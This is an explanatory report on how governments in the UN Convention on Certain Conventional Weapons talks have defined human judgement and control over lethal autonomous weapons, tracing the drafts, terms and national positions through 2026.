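# What governments mean by human judgement and control over AI: the positions in United Nations records

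## How human control of weapons became a subject of UN talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can identify, select and attack a target without further human action. Such weapons are older than the current debate about AI. Since the 1980s, many warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as the last defence against incoming missiles. A missile flying just above the waves leaves the crew only seconds to react, so they can set the gun to an automatic mode. The gun then searches the sky around the ship, tracks approaching objects, computes from their speed and course whether they are threats, and fires at those that are, without anyone approving each shot. People make their decisions earlier, when engineers set the criteria for a threat and an officer chooses when and where to turn on the automatic mode.

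The Phalanx has attracted little objection because it fires at fast objects, usually over open water and for short periods. A drone with the same functions is a harder case if it circles over a town for hours, looking for vehicles or people. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widely used.

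International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any other, and the states in the UN talks agree on this. Its most relevant rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so a gunner may fire on an army truck but not on a school bus. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, so a pilot who sees a wedding party passing an arms depot waits until the guests have gone.

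The people who plan and carry out attacks have to apply these rules, and the right answer changes with the circumstances. A truck that was a lawful target at noon may be carrying refugees at two o'clock. If a person switches on a machine at noon and it fires at two, has anyone made the judgement that the law requires? Diplomats have argued about versions of this question for more than a decade.

### The convention and its consensus rule

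Governments discuss human control of weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties add separate protocols to it. The five existing protocols cover landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things, and most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth. The CCW has 128 parties, including the major military powers, which is the main argument for holding the talks there.

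Since 2017 the parties have discussed the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations and is open to every party. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups can speak and submit papers but take no part in decisions.

The parties decide by consensus, which here means that nobody objects. ABC News reported that any single country can therefore stop an agreement. The rule covers procedure as well as substance. In November 2025 the parties' annual meeting, scheduled for three days, lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks.

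Negotiators who need 128 governments to raise no objection have a strong reason to choose wording that can be read in two ways. A delegation will block a sentence that commits it to something it rejects, but it has much less reason to block one it can interpret to its own liking, even if it knows that another delegation interprets it differently. In the group's mandate, for example, the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could work on those elements as draft treaty clauses, while opponents could treat them as material for voluntary guidance.

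The definition that the group adopted in September 2026 has the same quality. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines how its wording changed. Earlier drafts described such a system as weapons and "functionally integrated" technological components, while the adopted text has them "operating together". The Chair of the group told delegations that the new phrase meant the same but avoided terms that they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, since the battery can fire without the data, but the two could well be said to operate together. The definition also covers only systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile kills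 no one, but it could also hit a crewed aircraft, so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree on whether it covers the gun.

This ambiguity let states that distrust one another agree on a text at all, and the Chair defended the result by saying that consensus requires accommodation. But the disagreement remains, and it becomes a problem when somebody has to apply the text. Sari expects these questions to come back in any future negotiation.

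### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The subject reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on unlawful killings, urged governments to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on a framework for them. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to hold a meeting of experts, and informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to build on those meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties use review conferences to take stock of the convention, and had decided early on to hold them about every five years, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The next good opportunities for a decision were therefore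 2021 and 2026.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven short, non-binding guiding principles. These include that IHL applies fully, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that the interaction between human and machine should ensure compliance with the law. In the GGE's 2023 report, states went further and agreed not to use a weapon that is incapable of complying with IHL. They also named limits that they should place on other weapons where necessary, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. Many delegations took this as the start of a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

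The mandate for a set of elements dates from November 2023. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a draft during the second session of 2024 and revised it after each round of comments, so delegates called it the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states had taken that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote rather than consensus, had meanwhile called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

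The group adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News, dates the agreement to Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. The agreed text contains a definition, a statement that international humanitarian law applies, a requirement of "control and human judgement" whose terms states had fought over for years, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. More than twenty states reacted the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been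 in every earlier version. Russia and the United States expressed no regret about deletions, though the United States wanted more time on how existing law applies. These reactions are consistent with campaigners' accusation that the two countries had weakened the text, but they don't prove it, because the transcript does not include the decisive bargaining.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

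The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker decision, which gives the experts two more years, until 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It is still undecided whether that instrument will be binding.

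Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how a draft mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol was weakened. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the protocol was replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and that phrase was then removed. A text from about two in the morning still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on remarks delegates made in the corridors, but the end point agrees with other reports.

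Governments and campaigners have already interpreted the result in opposite ways. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling the mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons a significant step forward. Løvold called the same decision a failure to launch negotiations. The phrase "elaborate an instrument" fits both descriptions, which is presumably why it stayed in the text.

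How many states wanted a binding treaty depends on who is counting and what. Most of the figures come from Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 130 states | Support for a legally binding instrument, worldwide and in any forum |
| 98 states | Support for one at the midpoint of the Review Conference |
| More than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, as of August 2026 |

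Edwards (2026) gives the worldwide figure in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Stop Killer Robots gives the midpoint figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026) gives the lowest. A campaign has an interest in high numbers, but the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, which Ziegler quotes, also put support at the conference at nearly 100 countries. The figures can therefore safely be read as showing that a clear majority of the CCW's parties support a binding treaty.

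The campaign counts about a dozen states on the other side, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Lex International adds India to the main opponents of negotiations. These governments' statements in September varied more than the lists suggest. Russia was the most direct, saying it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise control. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, but did not explicitly reject an instrument. Singapore belongs in neither camp, since it also wants binding rules but argued that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective.

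### What each kind of record is worth

Anyone who wants to know what a government means by human control has to work from documents of very unequal value.

| Record | Who stands behind it | Value as evidence of a state's position |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted report | Every party, in the sense that none objected | Good for what a state will tolerate, poor for what it wants |
| Explanation of position | One state, commenting on a text it has let pass | The best guide to how that state reads an ambiguous clause |
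| National statement | One state or a named group | Direct evidence, though often general and sometimes a bargaining move |
| Working paper | Its named authors | The most detailed evidence, if the authors are states |
| Chair's draft | The Chair | Evidence of what the Chair thought could pass, and of no state's view |
| Unofficial transcript | Nobody | A way to find a statement, unsafe for exact words |

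Not all working papers come from states, so the authorship of each one needs checking. Of the five that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists for the 2026 sessions, only those of Egypt and Türkiye come from states. The others are by the ICRC, a private association and the Chair. States that co-sign a paper also may not support everything in it. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore jointly set out options for the next phase, one of which was to continue with the old mandate. In the same week, France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

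Chair's drafts are the most likely to mislead because they look like agreed law. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a warning that the group's consensus was only provisional and that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The warning was justified, since the passages that Brazil later found missing had been in the rolling text. A state that did not object to a phrase in December had still not agreed to it by September.

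Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and the UN attaches a notice that they are not official records. Some errors affect what speakers appear to say about human control. In the United Nations transcript, the Chair appears to report "a requirement of controlling human judgment", but judging by the other speakers' statements, he almost certainly said "control and human judgement". The software also renders LAWS as "laws" or "loss", so Brazil's call for a protocol on the regulation of LAWS appears as a call for one on the regulation of loss. When delegates spoke in Russian, French or Spanish, the software transcribed the interpreter's English, which is probably how the two-tier approach became a "double approach" in the French and Cuban statements.

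Paragraph numbers also changed between versions, so a reader needs the version's date and a description of what the paragraph covers, as well as its number, to identify a passage. The definition of an autonomous weapon was paragraph 1 of the rolling text. It became paragraph 25 when the Chair moved the elements into a draft report, circulated on 7 July 2026, that began with procedural sections. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) places the full set of elements at paragraphs 25 to 46 of that draft. The definition was still paragraph 25 in the adopted report, but much of the text after it was renumbered because the Chair issued further suggestions and then, on 3 September, a revised draft, and delegations were still cutting text on the last day.

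## The competing terms and who uses them

Almost every term that governments use for the human role in autonomous weapons contains the word judgement, the word control, or both. Judgement here means a person's decision, for instance that a building is a barracks and that the law permits an attack on it. Control is the power to make a weapon, or its effects, follow that decision. A person can have judgement without control, as when an officer realises that a missile is heading for the wrong house but cannot stop it. An operator who approves every strike a computer suggests, without looking, has control but makes no judgement.

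### Appropriate human judgement

The oldest term still in use is the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It appears in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued on 21 November 2012 as its internal policy for such weapons. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase.

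The judgement concerns the use of force, not the handling of the machine. A commander exercises it by studying the intelligence, choosing a valley and an hour, and launching a drone to look for tanks there, even if nobody operates the drone after launch. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The crew of a ship under missile attack may only have time to decide when to turn on the automatic gun, while staff planning a strike on a fixed building may have days to study it.

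The same working paper contains the best-known argument for preferring judgement to control. The United States wrote that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgement if he presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. The case is realistic and shows that control alone is not enough. It does not show that judgement alone is enough, and the example of the officer with the runaway missile suggests that it is not. The argument is also weak against the main rival term, "meaningful human control", because the people who coined that term included the word "meaningful" to exclude this kind of operator.

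Critics of the American term, "appropriate levels of human judgement", say it sets no minimum. The department itself decides what is appropriate, so an outsider cannot easily say which weapon would fail the test. In 2019 Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, listed the term among those too coarse to capture how people control weapons. His list also included "in the loop" (a person approves each attack) and "on the loop" (a person watches and can step in).

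### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons. British ministers had said that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. In an April 2013 paper on that policy, Article 36 asked what such control amounted to and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Without the words "individual attacks", a general could claim control over a month of strikes because he had approved the campaign at the start.

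Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 worked the idea out in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They began with two premises that they expected most people to accept. One was that a machine should not apply force without any human control at all. The other was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. From these they derived what control needs:

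- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- human judgement and action at the right time, with the possibility of stepping in;
- someone who answers for the result.

Meaningful human control therefore includes human judgement but requires more than that. For Roff and Moyes, a commander who decides carefully but cannot predict the weapon's behaviour does not have meaningful control. The Pentagon's directive also requires testing and training, but does not treat them as part of what judgement means.

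"Meaningful" is vague, as governments that dislike the word say, and so is "appropriate", but they are vague in different ways. "Appropriate" allows the required amount of judgement and control to vary with the situation, while "meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere, even if nobody has stated exactly where it lies. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on the morning of 1 September, Stop Killer Robots defended the idea of a universal minimum. It argued that the level of judgement and control should always be the same, namely sufficient, and that only the measures for reaching it should vary.

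Campaigners have kept the term "meaningful human control". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to retain every element of the Chair's draft that serves meaningful human control, and said a key component of such control is users' functional understanding of a system. Among governments, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 to negotiate a treaty that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, namely selecting and engaging targets. Sweden, Belgium and Peru said in September 2026 that they too had started from this position.

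How widely the broader idea of human control is accepted depends on the measure. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, called it a "broadly endorsed principle" in 2019. The United States told the group in September 2026 that it had never agreed on the terminology of human control. Both were right, because the group decides by consensus and a large majority can endorse a term for a decade without the group adopting it.

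### Interaction, involvement and national choice

The group did agree on a more neutral term, "human-machine interaction". Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* already includes the phrase in its summary of the group's discussions, and it entered one of the guiding principles in 2019. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI thought the addition reflected the growing attention to human control, but the principle contains neither "control" nor "judgement". The parties could all accept the phrase because it covers anything from reading an error message to firing a weapon, and so committed them to no particular division of labour between human and machine.

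A later summary by the group's Chair gives human-machine interaction and human control different status. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes human-machine interaction as a way for people to exercise responsibility for weapons. It lists human control among the policy options, as a principle that a political declaration might contain.

The United Kingdom prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", a term the Ministry of Defence set out in its June 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. According to the ministry, this could mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time or that people control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. "Involvement" also includes the work of designers, testers and lawyers. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September 2026, the British delegation explained its preference by saying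 that negotiators who focus on one moment in a weapon's life may overlook the governance and controls that people put in place at other moments.

That is a fair point about how armed forces work, but "involvement" is a very broad term. It covers a programmer who wrote part of the target-recognition software three years before an attack and has never heard of the village where the attack took place. The British delegation itself narrowed the idea, saying that the critical element is human judgement in applying the law and that "measures of control" put this judgement into effect. Denmark also spoke of human involvement, and said it could be flexible about the term as long as the text reflected the need for such involvement.

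Russia accepts the term "human control" more readily than the United States does. It told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control over the functioning of these weapons is important for compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its forms and methods. A week earlier, it had objected to a clause requiring people to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that the attack would comply with the law. The Russian delegate said that forecasts can turn out wrong and asked who would decide whether a forecast had been correct. Russia wanted to keep only the statement that human beings exercise control, directly or indirectly, in accordance with IHL.

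China also puts control first. Its delegate said on 1 September that human control should be the core of the provision and that human judgement is embedded in that control. On this view, requiring control already requires judgement, so a state need not name judgement separately. China nevertheless wanted to delete the references to limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, arguing that different battlefields call for different methods.

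The term a government prefers does not reliably show how much restriction it will accept. The United States rejects the term "human control", but on 1 September it listed three measures that it considers always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Russia, which supports the term, regarded the measures in the draft only as possible examples.

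### The compromise and its drafts

By March 2025 the Chair was asking delegations about "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement" from the United States, "control" from the campaigners and "context-appropriate" from the United Kingdom. Human Rights Watch (2025), which has long called for meaningful human control, described the phrase as a "related concept" and welcomed the Chair's background paper on it. Among the states that supported "meaningful human control", Sweden and Belgium later reminded the group that the new phrase was already a compromise for them, and Norway called it a major concession.

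Despite agreement on the words, delegates were still debating their meaning six months later, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In the December 2025 version of the rolling text, the GGE on LAWS treated human judgement and control as necessary for the weapons and their effects to comply with international law, and listed measures states "should" take to secure it.

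The Chair also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing obligations under IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The move suited governments that deny that existing law contains a separate duty of human control. It also gave supporters a reason to keep the phrase, since a rule specific to these weapons would add to existing law.

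In March 2026 the United States proposed to replace it with "good faith human judgement and care", which left out control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, wrote that many delegations rejected the new phrase as insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law. Most of the phrase had precedents. In their 2019 report, states had agreed that people make certain judgements in good faith on the information available at the time. "Care" resembles the duty of constant care to spare civilians in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

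The omission would have changed what a state has to show. Care describes how a person behaves, and a commander can be careful with any weapon by reading the manual, studying the map and asking his lawyer before he launches it. Control also depends on the weapon. If it can wander out of the chosen area and he cannot prevent that, he lacks control, however careful he was. Pakistan drew the same distinction in September, when it said that care is a standard of conduct and capacity is an ability to act. Its delegate argued that a duty of care alone would let a diligent commander satisfy the rule whatever the system was capable of doing.

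Varella, who works for a disarmament campaign, connects the American position with the US government's hostility to AI companies that limit military uses of their systems. She is inferring a motive, and the proposal also fits the argument for judgement that the United States had made since 2018. But she also reports alleged wording from OpenAI's contract with the department that complicates the American case against "control". It bars independent direction of autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If judgement and control differ as much as American diplomats maintain, a policy that requires human judgement might not trigger that clause.

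Egypt proposed a different compromise at the same March session. It suggested that, to ensure compliance with IHL, "human judgement and control" should be required throughout a weapon's life cycle. Egypt put the legal aim first to reassure governments that feared a new, free-standing rule, and required both judgement and control to satisfy governments that considered them the core of the text.

The Chair kept looking for his own solution. The United Nations transcript of 31 August lists a revised rolling text on 5 June, which went into the July draft report, and additional suggestions on 11 August. By the July draft, the clause on the human role no longer included "context-appropriate". It called for "human judgement and control" and stated that this did not imply constant direct human control. The United States had long objected to the adjective and wanted the text to spell out the relevant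 circumstances instead. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of "appropriate" because it feared the word would create a sliding scale. Cuba wanted the full phrase restored.

Then, in the August suggestions, the Chair turned the phrase round. It became "control and human judgement".

### Why word order mattered

In English, an adjective before a pair of nouns usually applies to both, so "human judgement and control" means human judgement and human control, but in "control and human judgement" the adjective applies only to judgement. The Chair told delegations on 1 September that he had inverted the phrase because several of them found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous.

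Israel feared that the old order, by presenting human judgement and control as a single concept, might lead readers to think that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It conceded that other readings were possible but thought that pairing the terms strongly suggested this one. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission, set limits and decide to activate the system, without supervising it continuously.

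The United States also argued from the ordinary meaning of control. Its delegate said that armed forces have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these controls put human judgements into effect. For example, when a missile destroys itself after a set time, the mechanism does the controlling, but a person decided on the time. Similarly, when Portugal insisted that control must be human too, the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require.

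Portugal objected that a reader could now suppose that control needs no human at all. Pakistan made this objection most fully. It argued that only people can draw the boundaries of the area, limit the duration, choose the kinds of target and keep the means of switching the weapon off. A text with "human" before "judgement" and nothing before "control", it said, could suggest that a machine can control itself. Peru was willing to accept the new word order but not any wording that would suggest control by the system.

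This reading was plausible. On the same afternoon, Finland used the word in the sense that Pakistan had warned about. Finland argued that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer call off an attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort it. Finland was describing a possible advantage of such weapons and did not propose to replace human control.

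Norway and Sri Lanka opposed the change for other reasons. Norway's delegate said that technology lets armed forces hand more and more tasks to machines, so the text should underline that humans remain central, that they interpret and apply the law, and that they can impose their conclusions on the system. Sri Lanka argued that war crimes require intent and knowledge, so a court would find it hard to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure if control became a technical matter. It wanted judgement to come first so that control would serve a person's legal and moral reasoning instead of being reduced to administrative oversight.

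The African Group of states had addressed the order of "judgement" and "control". Pakistan cited the group's joint statement as saying that human judgement precedes and informs control. Someone first works out what the law requires and then restrains the weapon accordingly. Egypt feared that if control came first, a state could call a system compliant because of its technical controls and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Austria found putting control first "not quite logical", since a person has to judge a situation before deciding how much control it needs, and may have to do so repeatedly.

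However, the argument about sequence does not explain which order each government supported. Japan agreed with the African Group that judgement comes before control, but supported putting control first in the text. China held that control includes judgement, but was ready to return to the version with judgement first. New Zealand disliked putting control first, partly because it might place more emphasis on supervisory control, while Israel disliked putting judgement first because it suggested continuous supervision. If either order can raise the same worry about supervision, the order cannot be its cause.

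The absence of "human" before "control" explains more. Human Rights Watch (2026), which urged states to adopt the draft in its current form or a stronger one, recommended linking "human" to both judgement and control. "Human control and human judgement" would have done this and kept the Chair's order. But the United States welcomed the change because it preferred "control" alone, so this wording would have undone the concession made by the inversion.

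The Chair tried to supply the missing adjective in another sentence. He described his suggestions as a package deal. The next sentence in the package stated that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly", whether by acting on the weapon while it operates or by limiting it beforehand. Greece, Spain and Bulgaria preferred the old order but could accept the new one on that basis. Mexico, Belgium and Panama were prepared to accept it if it came with a proposal by Ireland that people must retain both the judgement the law requires and the capacity to give effect to it. South Korea wanted more time to study the idea of retained capacity, and Israel had serious concerns about Ireland's wording.

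The delegations argued about word order for two days, but they were closer on substance than this might suggest. The United States said that people must exercise judgement about what the rules require and give effect to that judgement through control, directly or indirectly. Pakistan welcomed that remark and thought the gap between the camps was perhaps narrower than they believed. Germany considered the content of these paragraphs more important than the order of two words. The delegations did not settle how much power over the weapon a person needs to give effect to a judgement.

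### The adopted wording

The group kept the reversed order and adopted the phrase "control and human judgement". In a summary for the United Nations preparatory meeting, the Chair said that the provision requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures.

The reference to law had also moved toward the American position. The August version referred to international law in general, "in particular IHL", and the United States objected that this might suggest that control and judgement derived from other bodies of law. It proposed the narrower wording from the preamble of the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair then aligned his revised draft with that preamble.

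Governments began to interpret the phrase before they had adopted it. Türkiye told the group on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. The following week Austria and Russia both went back to the term "human control", which the group had just avoided, and still meant different things by it. Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, while Russia again spoke of human control in whatever form each state prefers.

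| Term | Main sponsors | Early record | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgement | United States | Directive 3000.09, November 2012 | A person's decision to use force, at a level that varies with the situation |
| Meaningful human control | Article 36, Stop Killer Robots, Austria, Belgium, Sweden, Peru | Article 36 paper, April 2013 | Enough information, time and power for the person's role to be more than a formality |
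| Human-machine interaction | All CCW parties, by consensus | GGE report, 2018; guiding principle, 2019 | Compliance with the law, with no fixed division of tasks |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | United Kingdom | Ministry of Defence policy paper, June 2022 | Human roles across the weapon's whole life |
| Human control, in forms each state chooses | Russia | September 2026, as a position Russia called unchanged | National discretion |
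| Human control that includes judgement | China | Statement of 1 September 2026 | Control as the core, with methods that suit the battlefield |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The Chair, later Sweden and many others | Chair's questions to the GGE, March 2025 | Both nouns human, with the amount left to context |
| Good faith human judgement and care | United States | GGE session, March 2026 | Conscientious conduct, with no mention of control |
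| Control and human judgement | The Chair, with support from the United States, Israel, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea | Chair's suggestions, 11 August 2026 | Human judgement, with room for automated means of control |

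## What must be controlled, and which decisions stay with a person

A government that demands human control over autonomous weapons could mean control of the machine or control of the damage it causes. A gunner, for example, has no control over an artillery shell once it leaves the barrel, but he still has a good deal of control over the damage, because he chose the target, the charge and the fuse, and knows roughly where the shell will land and how far the fragments will fly.

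### Control over effects

In the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, the ICRC told the Group of Governmental Experts on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules, which assume that users can anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. For example, a commander cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage without some idea of how many to expect, or aim only at soldiers with a weapon he cannot direct.

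Several governments share this view. In the United Nations transcript of the same morning, France said that a commander must reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them against a specific military objective and limit incidental harm. Switzerland said that control must let human judgement influence the system's operation in practice, including by limiting its anticipated effects. Like the ICRC, Bulgaria said that afternoon that the law does not technically demand human control at every stage but does require control over effects. Norway wanted control over both a weapon's operation and its effects, so that they stay in line with the intentions of the people in command.

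The United States comes close to this position, although it denies that control is a legal standard. It said that people need to limit harm to civilians and direct the effects against military objectives. It found the Chair's draft too weak on this point because the draft required only that people "can" limit the effects, and being able to limit them is not enough for a commander to comply with the law.

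The July 2026 draft also prohibited the use of systems if people cannot anticipate and limit the systems' effects in an attack as IHL requires. The ICRC listed this prohibition among the clauses that states had to keep, and the European Union also supported it.

Russia prefers the text to address the machine rather than its effects. It objected to forecasts in the general clause on control, and on 1 September it tried to remove effects from the clause on limits. It wanted that clause to state only that scale, target types, duration and area "can be limited", without giving the limiting of effects as the purpose.

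Existing law addresses wrong forecasts. Singapore pointed out in the United Nations afternoon session that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Ukraine recalled the "reasonable military commander", a standard developed by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Judges who apply it ask what a sensible commander would have expected with the information he had. The standard also partly answers Russia's question about who would decide whether a forecast had been correct.

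A demand for control over a weapon's effects, rather than over the machine itself, allows a weapon that nobody can steer after launch, provided that the user can predict and limit what it will do. But it rules out a weapon that an operator can steer at every moment if the operator cannot tell how far its explosion will reach.

### Direct and indirect control

The Chair's suggestions of August 2026 allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". An operator controls a drone directly by watching its camera feed and turning the drone away from a crowd, while an officer controls it indirectly by limiting it beforehand to attacking tanks in one valley for forty minutes. Czechia gave the fullest account of indirect control in the United Nations morning session. It said people can define a system's purpose, the kinds of target it may attack, its limits in space and time, and the conditions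 under which it starts and stops. Czechia also counted legal reviews and testing as indirect control, though they may take place years before an attack.

Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a critical legal loophole, according to the United Nations afternoon transcript. Its delegate argued that the word lets machines carry out attacks without live human supervision and reduces control to programming before the mission or oversight from a distance. She said this undermines distinction and precautions in a fast-changing battle.

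Sri Lanka is right about what the word permits. But the alternative, a rule of constant live supervision, would bar any weapon that loses contact with its operator, as drones do when an enemy jams their signals. It would still allow a ship's gun watched by a crew. Singapore doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully even in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Sri Lanka itself acknowledged the practical realities of operations and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

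Bangladesh and Nigeria could accept indirect control but feared that it might become a formality. Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become merely remote or procedural, and Nigeria asked for wording that would exclude nominal or ineffective involvement. An officer who signs the same sheet of limits every morning without looking at the map, for example, would be only nominally involved.

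An early draft, from July 2024, dealt with this danger in its definition of the weapon. One sentence extended the definition to weapons that require "only nominal human input after activation" (reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, 2024). Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", welcomed the sentence as a guard against bad-faith interpretations. The main sentence of the definition adopted in 2026, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, contains nothing similar.

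The United Kingdom connects indirect control to a person's decision differently. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to judge the harm and the military advantage they expect from an attack. The British "measures of control" put these legally relevant judgements into effect, and they apply both to the system and to the manner and environment of its use. The delegation asked the Chair to include this connection in the general clause. Japan supported the idea, and France had already called it promising.

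The British concept helps to distinguish real indirect control from control in name only. Suppose an officer expects villagers to return from the fields at six, so he sets the drone to stop at half past five. The time limit puts his judgement about this attack into effect. If he had copied the limit from last week's mission, it would not reflect any judgement about this attack. But the concept does not specify how good or how recent the judgement has to be.

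A judgement is also worth little without the measures that are supposed to follow it. The August wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. The Chair had added this condition to ensure that somebody makes the judgement. Pakistan feared that the determination could replace control, since a state could make it in good faith however little power it had over the weapon's later behaviour. New Zealand had raised a similar concern that morning, and the ICRC shared it. Switzerland concluded that armed forces must actually put the technical and operational measures in place.

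### Which weapons the control clauses cover

The clauses on human control apply only to weapons that meet the GGE's definition, which the group calls a characterisation. The definition is based on three functions: identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon identifies a target when it recognises a shape in its sensor data as a tank, for example. It selects the target when it chooses that tank over the one beside it, and engages the target when it fires. Italy said in the United Nations transcript of 31 August that an autonomous weapon has autonomy in all three functions. France added that a system with autonomy in only one part of the process falls outside the definition. An example of such a system is a missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer.

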